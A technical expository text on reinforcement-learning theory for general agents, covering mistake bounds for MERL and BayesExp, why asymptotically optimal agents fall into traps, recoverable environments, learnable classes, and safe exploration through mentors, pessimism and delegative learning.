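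A single test cannot show which of the two predictions is wrong, but over many tests the true environment's errors cancel out on average, while a false environment's errors accumulate. After E tests of an environment, chance alone produces a total error of the order of √E. MERL therefore removes an environment when its total error exceeds √(2E · ln(E/δ₁)), where δ₁ is a small fraction of δ.

With high probability, the number of mistakes is at most of the order of

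N/(ε²(1 − γ)) · log²(N/(δε)),

if we leave out smaller logarithmic factors. There are N environments to test, it takes about 1/ε² tests to detect an error of size ε, and each test lasts about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The bound grows as N log² N with the size of the class. Like the optimist's bound, it is a worst-case bound. The constants are enormous: for ten environments, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the proof allows about 10¹⁴ mistakes.

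The dependence on N cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors. Lattimore and colleagues show this with N environments that share the same N actions, with a different action slightly better than the rest in each environment. An agent has to try every action often enough to detect a difference of size ε, so the factor N/(ε²(1 − γ)) is unavoidable.

Sunehag and Hutter object that MERL explores wherever its hypotheses disagree, even if the result cannot matter. For example, it may test an option with a value between 0 and 0.3 when another is certain to give 0.9. They propose keeping MERL's rule for removing environments but always acting on the most favourable one that remains. They prove a bound of the same order for this agent only when it maximises the next reward alone, and conjecture it for longer horizons. The earlier paper *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012)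 left finite bounds for stochastic classes to future work.

### A Bayesian agent with a nearly optimal bound

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) proves a better bound for a version of BayesExp that starts with equal weights on N environments. The agent measures the distance between each environment's predictions for the next d steps and the mixture's as the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. If this distance exceeds ε/4 for some environment under one of the candidate policies, the agent follows that policy for d steps. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

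In each exploration phase, the agent adds the squared distance for each environment to that environment's running total, and removes any environment whose total exceeds ln(4N/δ²). With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the true environment's total never reaches this limit, so the agent never removes it. The prediction guarantee ensures this because the mixture's predictions cannot keep differing from the true ones.

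Each exploration phase adds at least (ε/4)² to the total of some remaining environment. The number of phases is therefore at most about

N · ln(4N/δ²) · 16/ε².

For the same ten environments as before, this is about 155,000 phases. The agent can also make mistakes between these phases, because its value is already low when it is likely to start exploring soon. Counting mistakes both during and between phases, Lattimore and Hutter get a total of about 1.9 billion, compared with 10¹⁴ for MERL. Part of the improvement comes from using observations as well as rewards to test the environments.

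They also show that this bound is almost minimax, meaning that no agent can have a much lower one in the worst case. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives a reward of 1 with a probability slightly above or below 1/2. The better action changes once, at a different time in each of the N environments. Only the second action gives any information, so to be right at all the possible times with high probability, an agent must test it about ln(N/δ)/ε² times in each of about N periods. The upper bound exceeds the resulting lower bound only by a constant factor and a factor of about ln(1/ε).

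The agent makes fewer mistakes when the environments are easy to tell apart. Suppose there are ten bandits, each with ten arms and a different best arm, and the agent maximises only the next reward. With δ = 0.05, the limit is about 750,000 mistakes if the best arm's probability of paying off is 0.02 higher than the others', and about 7,500 if the difference is 0.2.

Although the agent uses a prior, this is a worst-case bound, not a weight bound. The proof can be adapted to unequal weights by setting the limit for each environment ν to ln(4/(w(ν)δ²)). The number of exploration phases then depends on the sum of these limits over all N environments, including the false ones. This sum is lowest when the weights are equal. For ten environments, it is about 97 with equal weights and about 136 if one environment has weight 0.991 and the others have 0.001 each, even if the favoured environment is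 the true one.

### Why acting can cost N when prediction costs log N

A predictor that weights N sources equally has a total expected squared error of at most ln N, but an agent with N candidate environments may have to make about N/2 mistakes, as in the resettable lock example.

BayesExp's bound contains both a logarithm and a factor of N. The logarithm limits how much evidence the agent needs to rule out one environment. The factor N appears because each environment may have a different optimal policy, and testing one policy may provide no evidence about the others. A predictor avoids this factor because each symbol is evidence about all the sources.

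Many classes have enough structure to avoid the factor N. Sunehag and Hutter describe environments as combinations of laws, where each law predicts only some features of the next observation. When an observation contradicts a law, the agent can remove all environments that contain that law. For deterministic environments, the optimist's bound then holds with N − 1 replaced by the number of laws minus the smallest number needed to define a complete environment.

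Suppose each observation consists of the same 20 binary digits, which the agent does not know. There are 1,048,576 such environments but only 40 laws, one for each possible value of each digit. At most 20 refutations can occur, so with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 the bound falls from about 240 million mistakes to about 4,600. The silent lock has no such short list of laws, because the optimistic agent could then open it in far fewer attempts than the minimum any policy needs, which is impossible.

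The same benefit applies to Markov decision processes. With ten states and two actions, there are 20 state-action pairs, each of which can lead to any of the ten states. If transitions are deterministic and the rewards are known, there are 10²⁰ possible environments but only 200 laws of the form "this action in this state leads to that state". One law for each pair is true, so at most 180 can be refuted.

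Recent bounds for Markov decision processes also depend on structure rather than on the number of models. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that finding a policy within ε of optimal takes S · A · H³/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the episode length. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) analyses an algorithm whose confidence threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of models. The silent lock rules out a general bound that depends only on this logarithm, so a general bound that uses it must also account for how much one trial reveals about the other models.

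Knowledge about good policies can help much less than knowledge about the environment. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (2026) considers a learner whose set of policies includes an optimal one. The learner can escape traps by restarting from states drawn from a fixed distribution. Even if this distribution covers the states that the policies visit, the number of runs needed can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Under a stricter coverage condition, it can still grow exponentially with the square root of that length.

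### Infinite classes and the computable environments

The number of mistakes can have a finite bound even for an infinite class, if a finite number of environments approximate all those in the class closely enough. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the most that any policy's value can differ between them after any history. If N balls of radius ε cover the class, a modified MERL has the same bound with this N, for mistakes larger than 2ε. Such a cover exists for every ε if the class is compact under this distance.

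One example is the class of all two-armed bandits that pay 0 or 1. With γ = 0.99, two bandits whose payout probabilities differ by at most 0.0005 have values within 0.05 of each other for every policy. A grid of 1,000 probabilities per arm is therefore fine enough, which makes a million bandits. The bound is finite but very loose, because there are only two arms to learn about.

The class of all computable environments has no finite cover. The earlier examples νₖ, in which the action "down" gives reward 1 from step k on, show this when k is restricted to multiples of 100. At the step when "down" starts to give reward in one of these environments, always playing "down" has a value of 1 there and at most 0.37 in every one with a larger k. Any two of these infinitely many environments are therefore at least 0.63 apart, so finitely many small balls cannot cover them.

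Even without a cover, some agent may still have a finite bound. In these environments, an agent could find the change within a bounded time by playing "down" at random with a small fixed probability. But Lattimore and colleagues state that no agent has a finite bound for the class of all computable environments, and a prediction task is enough to show why.

Suppose an agent must guess n fixed bits, one per step, and receives reward 1 for each correct guess. Every string of n bits defines a computable environment. Averaged over all strings, any agent guesses half of the bits correctly, so while many bits remain, its value is about 1/2 on average, compared with an optimal value of 1. On some string, the agent therefore makes a number of mistakes proportional to n, and n can be arbitrarily large. Even a bound of ln N would be infinite here, because N is infinite.

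With a bounded horizon, Inq makes only finitely many mistakes in each computable environment with probability 1, but no single number bounds its mistakes in every such environment.

Sunehag and Hutter also extend the optimist to infinite lists of deterministic environments. The agent starts with a few environments and adds more over time, according to a budget that the designer sets. For an agent that maximises only the next reward, the number of mistakes up to step t is at most the budget at step t plus a constant, the time until the agent adds the true environment. If the budget is √t, the share of steps that are mistakes goes to zero, whatever the order of the list. The order acts as a prior, so this limit holds for every prior. However, the agent cannot add the millionth environment on the list before about step 10¹², and if that is the true environment, the number of mistakes has no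 useful bound until then. A slower-growing budget would reduce the later mistakes but extend this wait.

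## When does near-optimal behaviour add up to high total reward?

Optimality in the limit and bounds on mistakes both allow an agent to fall into a trap and lose almost all the reward it could have had. This matters because the behaviour needed to meet such a guarantee leads agents into traps.

### Why a strongly optimal agent tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under one assumption about the true environment, an agent that is strongly optimal in every computable environment ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. They show that any event, such as "all rewards from now on are 0", either happens or becomes inaccessible, so the theorem holds without a definition of destruction.

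An event remains accessible if a program can recognise some situation that recurs infinitely often, and following some computable policy for k steps from that situation causes the event with probability at least ε. The numbers k and ε > 0 must be the same each time. If the agent's own destruction becomes inaccessible, the agent counts as incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world can normally find a way to destroy itself.

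The *No Heaven Assumption* is that the agent's value in the true environment μ does not come arbitrarily close to 1 as time goes on:

lim sup V(π, μ, hₜ) < 1 with probability 1.

The agent may still get reward 1 infinitely often. If its rewards alternate between 1 and 0, for instance, its value is about 0.5 for a discount factor of 0.99.

To illustrate the proof, suppose a robot earns 0.5 per step on safe ground. It can also cross a narrow ridge, which takes three moves and earns nothing. Each crossing destroys the robot with probability 0.01 and otherwise returns it to safe ground. The proof shows that a strongly optimal agent keeps crossing for as long as it survives.

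1. Suppose the agent makes the first move onto the ridge only n − 1 times and then never again. Consider a second environment that is identical to μ until the n-th such move and gives reward 1 forever after it. The agent sees the same history in both, so it never makes that move. Its value stays below 1 by a fixed margin, although a single move would raise it to 1. This contradicts strong optimality, so the agent makes the first move infinitely often.
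2. Now suppose it makes the first two moves in a row only n − 1 times. In another environment, reward 1 forever follows the n-th such pair. Each time the agent has made the first move, it is one step away from that reward, and by the previous step this happens infinitely often. It must therefore complete the pair infinitely often as well.
3. The same argument applies to the third move.

All these environments are computable, because a program only has to count moves. In general, the agent follows every computable deterministic policy, for any number of steps, from every recognisable situation that recurs infinitely often. The robot survives 100 crossings with probability 0.37, 1,000 crossings with probability 0.00004, and infinitely many with probability 0.

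The agent crosses because the next crossing might bring permanent reward, and no number of unrewarded crossings can rule this out. Strong optimality forces an agent to test every false promise of this kind. A dogmatic prior has the opposite effect on AIXI, keeping it from testing a threat that is false. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

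### How far the theorem reaches

A second theorem covers weakly optimal agents in situations that recur in a positive share of all steps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even where the No Heaven Assumption fails. The more recent AIQI does too, because its random actions eventually produce every finite sequence of actions.

The assumption is mild. It holds, for example, in any environment that never gives a reward above 0.9. It fails if the agent can get almost the highest possible reward forever. Such an agent could safely stop exploring, because nothing it found could give it much more reward.

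The word "inaccessible" also covers harmless cases. Someone may put a fence around the ridge, or the agent may be a chess program, which isn't incapacitated but could never destroy itself. The danger may also fade with time. If the n-th crossing destroys the robot with probability 1/(n + 1)², the robot survives infinitely many crossings with probability 1/2. The theorem counts destruction as inaccessible here because the chance of it eventually falls below any fixed ε.

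The theorem also doesn't limit how long it takes for the agent to be destroyed. Inq may need about 10³⁰ attempts to complete a given ten-step expedition, so it might not reach a trap that takes ten exact steps within any practical lifetime. A reward that takes ten exact steps to reach would be delayed just as long, and so would the agent's good behaviour.

Finally, the theorem applies only to agents with a guarantee in every computable environment, including those where the n-th crossing leads to permanent reward. AIXI has no such guarantee and may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. The paper calls this reasonable given the theorem. In the earlier examples, the same habit made AIXI miss a reward it could have had safely. AIXI's prior determines whether it stops at a deadly ridge or at a harmless slot machine.

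The paper also criticises the usual way around the problem, which is to assume that the environment is ergodic. It argues that this assumption may have led researchers "entirely astray" in working out how to explore dangerous environments safely. But no agent can guarantee sublinear regret without some assumption of this kind, so it is useful to know how weak the assumption can be.

### Environments in which mistakes fade

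Leike and colleagues call an environment μ recoverable if the effect of any past behaviour on the obtainable value disappears over time. Let π* be the optimal policy for μ, and let E with a policy as subscript be the expectation when that policy chose the first t − 1 actions. The condition is

sup over all π of | E_π\*[V\*(μ, hₜ)] − E_π[V\*(μ, hₜ)] | → 0 as t → ∞.

The first term is the value still obtainable at step t after optimal behaviour. The second is the value still obtainable after another policy π, possibly the worst one, has acted instead. In the example with two doors, the difference between heaven and hell stays at 1 forever, so the condition fails. In a slot machine it holds trivially, because past pulls don't change what the arms pay.

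Between these extremes, whether an environment is recoverable can depend on the discount function. Suppose the best policy earns 1 per step, and a wrong action sends the agent on a ten-step detour with reward 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, those ten steps carry 9.6 percent of the remaining weight at every age. A mistake just before step t therefore reduces the obtainable value by 9.6 percent, however large t is, and the environment isn't recoverable. With the weights γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t, the same detour carries about 39 percent of the remaining weight at step 100 but 0.5 percent at step one million. The environment is then recoverable, because the horizon grows and the detour's share of the remaining weight shrinks toward zero.

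The same holds for a much larger class, the weakly communicating partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) with finitely many states. A POMDP has hidden states that follow the Markov property, and the agent sees only observations that depend on them. A POMDP is weakly communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. Leike and colleagues note that all of these processes are recoverable if the effective horizon grows without bound. With a fixed discount factor, these processes are in general not recoverable.

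### From small shortfalls to small regret

Recoverability closes the gap between shortfall and regret for agents that are optimal in mean. Leike and colleagues prove that such an agent has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class, provided that the discount function meets three conditions:

- Every weight is positive. Otherwise the agent is indifferent to some steps and may lose a lot of reward in them.
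- The weights never increase. If they went up and down, the agent could accept large losses in the steps with low weight.
- The effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. If it grew in proportion to age, a single exploration phase could take up a fixed share of the agent's whole life so far, and this could happen again and again.

The proof compares the agent with the policy that earns the most reward over the first m steps. Recoverability means that both can obtain almost the same value from any late step on. The agent gets almost all of the value it can obtain because it is optimal in mean. The other policy's expected discounted reward from any late step on is therefore at most slightly higher than the agent's.

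It remains to turn discounted rewards into a plain sum. Let dₖ be the rival's expected advantage at step k, and suppose that from step t₀ on, the discounted average of all future advantages is always below ε. A lemma then gives

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ ≤ t₀ + ε · (m − t₀ + 1) + H · (1 + ε)/(1 − ε),

where H is the effective horizon at step m. The first term allows for the loss of all reward before t₀. The second allows for a loss of ε per step after that, and the third for a loss near the end that later rewards would have made up. With ε = 0.01, t₀ = 10,000 and a discount factor of 0.99, the regret after a million steps is at most about 20,400, or 0.02 per step. After 100 million steps, it is at most about 0.01 per step. Since ε can be as small as we like, the regret per step goes to zero.

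Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment can have linear regret. Suppose it can choose either reward 1 for 100 steps and 0 forever after, or reward 0.5 forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first option has a value of 0.63 and the second 0.5, so the optimal policy takes the first. After 1,000 steps it has earned 100 when it could have earned 500. Leike attributes such losses to discounting, which makes the agent short-sighted, so the recoverability condition has to rule out these losses as well as traps.

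The converse of the theorem is false. The earlier agent that tests the worthless action "down" at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on loses only 9.5 in reward over its first million steps, and its regret is sublinear. But its value drops at every test, so it is not optimal in mean.

Thompson sampling is optimal in mean for every prior that gives the true environment positive weight, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class. Only the true environment has to be recoverable. The class may contain every computable environment, with all their traps and false threats, and the prior may be dogmatic. In the two-candidate slot machine, for example, Thompson sampling's expected total loss stays finite, while AIXI's grows at every step.

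This result limits regret for every prior, which makes it the strongest prior-free guarantee so far for a universal agent. It gives no rate, because t₀ depends on the prior and nobody can calculate it without knowing the true environment. The guarantee is also less useful for Inq, because Inq needs a bounded horizon, and with a bounded horizon even the ten-step detour makes an environment unrecoverable. Thompson sampling, by contrast, can use weights such as e^(−√t)/√t, for which the horizon grows, but more slowly than the agent's age.

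### Learnable classes

Guarantees for a late step have another weakness if the discount factor is fixed. With a discount factor of 0.99, all rewards after step 1,000 together make up only 0.004 percent of the total weight at the first step. An agent that behaves well only after step 1,000 can therefore lose nearly all of the discounted reward available at the start. A different kind of limit avoids this problem by measuring the loss from the first step and letting the discount factor approach 1.

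A family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, learns a class of environments if its scaled regret goes to zero in every environment of the class as γ goes to 1. The class is learnable if some such family learns it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a rule of thumb for learnability, namely that no mistake made within a short period may lose too much reward in any environment of the class.

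If an agent is patient enough, any fixed amount of exploration has little effect on its total reward. The first 1,000 steps carry more than 99.99 percent of the total weight for γ = 0.99, about 10 percent for γ = 0.9999 and 0.1 percent for γ = 0.999999. On the silent lock with 20 binary digits, an agent that tries the codes in random order has an expected scaled regret of about 0.38 for γ = 0.999999, but only about 0.005 for γ = 0.99999999. The class of resettable locks of all lengths is learnable, although it is infinite and has no common limit on the number of attempts needed. The class of locks that allow only one attempt is not learnable, because even a patient agent can't try again after a wrong code.

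A countable class of environments is learnable whenever all its finite subsets are. To prove this, we can list the environments and, for each γ, use a family that learns the first N. We let N grow without bound as γ approaches 1, but slowly enough that the regret in all N environments still goes to zero. Every environment is eventually among the first N, so the regret goes to zero in each environment in the class.

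Learnability, unlike sublinear regret, allows the policy to depend on the discount factor γ. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that sublinear regret can be impossible even in a single known environment, whereas a class with only one environment is always learnable. For example, suppose an agent gets no reward while it waits. When it stops waiting, it gets reward 1 per step for as many steps as it has waited, then 0 forever. Over m steps, the best plan is to wait for half of them, which earns about m/2. A policy that stops waiting after k steps never earns more than k in total, so its regret grows linearly with m, as does the regret of a policy that waits forever. But for each γ there is a best time to stop waiting, which is after 69 steps for γ = 0.99 and after 693 for γ = 0.999.

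### Bayes-optimal agents learn every countable learnable class

In a learnable class, Bayes-optimal agents have the guarantee that they lack in the class of all computable environments. Let R(π, ν) be the scaled regret of policy π in environment ν. The Bayesian regret of π is its average under the prior:

B(π) = sum over all ν of w(ν) · R(π, ν).

Suppose the class is countable and learnable by the policies σ, and every environment has positive prior weight. Let π be the Bayes-optimal policy for the same discount factor as σ. The proof has three steps.

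1. The Bayesian regret of σ goes to zero as γ goes to 1. For any δ > 0, finitely many environments have a combined weight of at least 1 − δ. For γ close enough to 1, the regret of σ is below δ in each of them. The remaining environments add at most δ, because scaled regret is never above 1. The total is therefore below 2δ.
2. The Bayesian regret of π is no higher than that of σ. The optimal values in the sum do not depend on the policy, so the policy with the highest value in the mixture also has the lowest Bayesian regret.
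3. No term in the sum is negative, so w(μ) · R(π, μ) ≤ B(π) for the true environment μ. Hence

R(π, μ) ≤ B(π)/w(μ) ≤ B(σ)/w(μ) → 0.

This limit also holds for every member of the class and every positive prior. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a possible "frequentist" justification for Bayesian agents, because if some family of policies does well in each environment separately, the Bayes-optimal family does too.

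As in the bound for a single environment, the weight of the true environment enters as 1/w(μ), not as a logarithm. If the learning family has a Bayesian regret of 0.0001 and w(μ) is 0.001, the bound is 0.1. If w(μ) is one in a million, the bound is 100 and gives no information until the agent is far more patient.

The required patience can be extreme. In the earlier example of the Bayes-optimal agent that stops testing "down", the last test may come at step 7 for γ = 0.99 and at step 20 for γ = 0.999999. γ would have to be within about 10⁻³⁰¹ of 1 to guarantee that the agent is still testing at step 1,000.

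### Why the dogmatic prior is not a counterexample

A dogmatic prior gives every environment positive weight but can still make AIXI pull the worse arm forever. (The essay on infra-Bayesianism calls every positive prior "non-dogmatic", which would include this one.) The learning theorem requires the whole class of environments to be learnable. The class of all computable environments is not learnable because it contains traps, so the theorem does not apply to AIXI, even though the true environment in the example has no traps. More patience does not help AIXI, because the threatened punishment is permanent.

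In a learnable class, the threat has to be temporary. Let arm A pay 0.3 in both of two candidate environments. In the true one, with weight p, arm B pays 0.9. In the false one, pulling B leads to 1,000 steps with reward 0, after which the agent can go back to A. Trying B once has a higher expected value than always pulling A if

p · 0.6 > (1 − p) · 0.3 · (1 − γ^1000).

With p = 1/11, this is true when γ is above about 0.99978. An agent with γ = 0.99 never tries B, while one with γ = 0.9999 tries it immediately and discovers that the threat was false. If p is one in a million, γ must be within about 2 · 10⁻⁹ of 1.

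So for every prior that gives the true environment positive weight, some γ is close enough to 1 to overcome this threat. No single γ works for all priors, because for any fixed γ a small enough p keeps the agent on A. The theorem lets γ go to 1 after the prior is chosen, whereas a dogmatic prior has weights chosen for a known γ. This is also why a Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed discount factor can fail even if its class contains only slot machines, as in the first example of an agent that always goes right.

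### Where familiar classes stand

Bandits are the easiest case. A simple policy learns any class of them by playing the arm with the best average so far and trying the others less and less often. A finite POMDP is called communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1. According to the essay on infra-Bayesianism, every class of communicating POMDPs is also learnable. Ergodic Markov decision processes, as Hutter defines them, are the case in which the agent sees the state. His definition requires only that some policy visits every state infinitely often, not that every policy does.

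| Class | Members recoverable with a fixed discount factor | Members recoverable with a growing horizon | Class learnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | yes | yes | yes |
| Finite ergodic Markov decision processes | in general no | yes | yes |
| Finite communicating POMDPs | in general no | yes | yes |
| All computable environments | no | no | no |

In 2002 Hutter proved an early form of the learning theorem, the original version of his self-optimising theorem, which uses a lifetime of m steps instead of a discount factor close to 1. Suppose there is a policy for each lifetime m, and the average reward of these policies converges to the optimum in every environment of the class as m grows. Then the average reward of the Bayes-optimal policies does too. The condition is clearly also necessary.

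For ergodic processes, Hutter satisfies the condition with a crude policy that acts at random for about m^(2/3) steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the policy that is optimal for those estimates. With m = 1,000,000, the random phase takes 10,000 steps, or 1 percent of the agent's lifetime, and the errors in the estimates are of the order of 1 percent. The average loss per step is therefore of the order of m^(−1/3). If the class is finite, the Bayes-optimal agent's loss is of the same order, but with a larger constant. The constants can be enormous. For example, with ten states, two actions and transition probabilities as low as 0.1, the proof guarantees only a chance of about 2 in 10¹² that nine random actions lead to a given state.

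This version considers a separate agent for each lifetime, whereas the discounted version, which explained why AIXI could take over from an exploring policy, follows one agent as it ages. To apply the discounted version to ergodic processes, Hutter uses comparison policies that ignore the history and start exploring afresh at step k. This works only if the exploration takes up a vanishing share of the remaining weight, so the horizon has to grow without bound.

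Later work varies both parts of the theorem. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011) measures success by the ratio of the agent's future reward to the best obtainable reward, and proves that this ratio goes to 1 for a Bayesian agent if suitable comparison policies exist. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) gives sufficient conditions for one agent to attain the best possible reward in the limit in every environment in a countable class, including environments more general than POMDPs.

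Thompson sampling can use the class of all computable environments, and its regret is sublinear whenever the true environment is recoverable. With a Bayes-optimal agent, the designer must instead choose a class without traps from the start, and the learning theorem does not apply if the true environment lies outside that class.

The essay on infra-Bayesianism gives an example in which Bayes-optimal behaviour wastes reward. The agent loses a little reward each time it takes a certain action, which has no other effect in the true environment. However, its observations spell out a message in Morse code promising a long run of reward if it keeps taking the action until a certain step. When the reward fails to arrive, a new message contains an apology and the same promise for a later step. Each hypothesis in the agent's class describes one such promise that comes true, and none describes an endless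 series of false ones. No hypothesis contains a trap, so the class is learnable. Yet with a suitable prior, the Bayes-optimal agent believes one message after another and keeps taking the action for a substantial share of its expected lifetime, however patient it is.

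## What weaker promises can be kept without restricting the environment?

Bayes-optimal agents learn only classes without traps, and an agent that becomes optimal in every computable environment eventually tries whatever could destroy it. A designer who wants to keep all computable environments, including those with traps, has to accept a weaker guarantee than optimal reward. One option is to compare the agent with a mentor who can act in its place. Another is to guarantee only the reward the agent could secure in the worst case over a set of environments.

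### Exploring only through a mentor

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter respond to their own negative theorem with an agent called Mentee. At each step, Mentee either chooses an action itself or lets a mentor choose. When Mentee chooses, it maximises expected reward under its mixture, as AIXI does. It explores only by deferring to the mentor, who can be a person or another program and need not be an expert.

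Mentee has one prior over environments and another over the policies the mentor might follow. It uses them to calculate the expected information gain about both from letting the mentor act for m steps. The probability of deferring rises with this information gain, by almost the same formula as Inq's.

The guarantee requires that both priors have finite entropy and give the truth positive weight, and that the horizon is bounded. Then, with probability 1, the probability of deferring goes to zero and

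lim inf [V(Mentee, μ, hₜ) − V(mentor, μ, hₜ)] ≥ 0.

The proof resembles the one for Inq. The information gain from watching the mentor must shrink toward zero, and the mixture then correctly predicts both what would happen if the mentor took over and the agent's own rewards. Since the agent's policy has the highest value under the mixture, its true value cannot keep falling short of the mentor's. An agent that always defers would trivially match the mentor, so the theorem's contribution is to show that Mentee needs less and less help. Mentee may also do better than the mentor.

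This theorem gives an every-prior limit with a lower benchmark, for priors of finite entropy. In the slot machine example, Mentee overcomes the dogmatic prior if the mentor sometimes pulls arm B, because the first reward of 0.9 refutes the threat. If the mentor only ever pulls arm A, the theorem allows Mentee to do the same forever, earning 0.3 per step when 0.9 is available.

The guarantee compares values from the history Mentee has reached, so it doesn't count the harm from a trap that Mentee has already entered and the mentor would have avoided. Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that only the agent's exploration is safe. Mentee can still destroy itself while acting on its own if its mixture wrongly predicts that a dangerous action is good.

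An approximation of Mentee was also tested in 10 × 10 mazes in which each tile held a trap with probability 0.2. A trap gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. The result fits the theory, but the test used the most favourable case, a mentor who knows every trap.

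### Assuming the worst among credible environments

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) also make the agent cautious when it acts on its own. Their agent ranks environments by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value among these environments. For example, if the posterior weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and β is 0.95, the agent considers only the first three environments. This is Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent with the maximum over environments replaced by a minimum.

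A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, so this one also needs a mentor. At each step it samples an environment and a mentor policy from its posterior and calculates that policy's value in that environment. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is 0. As with Mentee, its value in the limit is at least the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Both results hold for every β between 0 and 1 and every prior that gives positive weight to the true environment and the mentor's true policy, provided the true rewards stay above some positive number. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long this convergence takes.

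Their second theorem concerns safety, and it covers the agent's whole life. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the robot driving off a certain cliff. Define a twin of the true environment μ, written μ_E, that behaves exactly like μ until E happens and then gives reward 0 forever. If c_E is the ratio of the twin's prior weight to that of μ, then

probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own action ≤ (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)).

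The denominator is simply the twin's prior weight. The proof has four steps.

1. As long as E has not happened, μ and its twin predict the same percepts, so the ratio of their weights stays at c_E.
2. The posterior weight of the true environment rarely falls far. For any k, the probability that it ever drops to w(μ)/k or below is at most 1/k.
3. With at least the probability that the theorem states, the twin's weight therefore stays above 1 − β for the agent's whole life. All other environments together then weigh less than β, so the twin must be among those that the agent considers.
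4. Any policy that causes E immediately has value 0 in the twin, so its worst-case value is 0. The agent chooses a policy with a higher worst-case value or, if there is none, defers.

Nobody has to tell the agent what E is. The class only has to contain the twin, which Cohen and Hutter ensure by including all environments that a program can simulate within certain time and memory limits. The event must be recognisable within corresponding limits.

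Leike built his dogmatic prior from the same kind of twins. They keep AIXI from pulling a harmless arm and the pessimist from driving off a real cliff. Like AIXI, the pessimist cannot tell the harmless case from the dangerous one. If the mentor has never pulled arm B, pulling it is an unprecedented event, and with β close enough to 1 the pessimist will probably never pull it on its own.

However, the agent can do better than the mentor by choosing among actions the mentor has already taken. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives reward 1, and "tails", which gives 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually chooses heads on clearly more than half of all steps, whatever β is.

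The prior affects the safety theorem's bound through the twin's weight itself, not its logarithm. If w(μ) is 0.001 and c_E is 0.01, the twin's weight is 0.00001. To keep the probability of causing E below 1 percent, 1 − β must be at most one in ten million. With β = 0.95, the bound is uninformative. For any fixed β, some prior gives the twin too little weight for the theorem to be useful, so the designer has to consider the prior when setting β.

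Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for the first N steps, so that the true environment gains weight before the agent acts on its own. This raises w(μ) but does not change c_E as long as E does not happen. Even if w(μ) rose to 0.9 in the example, β would still have to be about 0.9999.

### Low regret despite traps

The reward guarantees for Mentee and the pessimist hold only late in the agent's life and cover only the reward available from the situation it is in by then. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* bounds regret from the first step, for finite Markov decision processes that may contain traps. The agent can delegate any action to an adviser and observes what the adviser does. Kosoy calls the adviser sane if, in every state, it never takes an action that leads into a trap and it takes an optimal action with a probability above some ε.

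A version of the heaven-and-hell pair shows why this is enough. At every step, the agent can rest, take action a, or take action b. Resting gives a reward of 0.5. In the first environment, a gives a reward of 1 and can be repeated forever, while b ends all reward. In the second environment, the effects of a and b are swapped.

Without help, the best worst-case scaled regret is 0.5, because guessing between a and b is on average no better than resting.

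Suppose the agent also has an adviser who rests 90 percent of the time, takes the good action the other 10 percent and never takes the fatal one. The agent delegates until the adviser does something other than rest. If the adviser takes a, then a cannot be fatal. This rules out the second environment, so the agent takes a on its own from then on.

This takes ten delegations on average, and the expected loss in total reward is 4.5. The scaled regret is about 0.04 with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 0.0005 with 0.9999. An agent that always delegates would have a scaled regret of 0.45, because the adviser mostly rests. The agent's initial weights for the two environments don't matter, because a single good action from the adviser rules out the false environment.

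Kosoy's general algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling in which each hypothesis describes both the environment and the adviser. The agent discards hypotheses whose weight falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, the action could be a trap, so the agent delegates to the adviser.

For N hypotheses, the scaled regret in each of them is at most a constant times

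[N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions and τ measures how much a non-fatal error can cost. This holds once γ is close enough to 1. The number of delegations grows only as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so the adviser acts on a vanishing share of the agent's effective lifetime.

This is a worst-case bound, but it is useful only to extremely patient agents. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and τ = 10, the bound falls below 0.1 only if 1 − γ is below about 3 · 10⁻¹³, even with a constant of 1. The algorithm also starts from equal weights. With a dogmatic prior, it might discard the true environment at the start for having too little weight.

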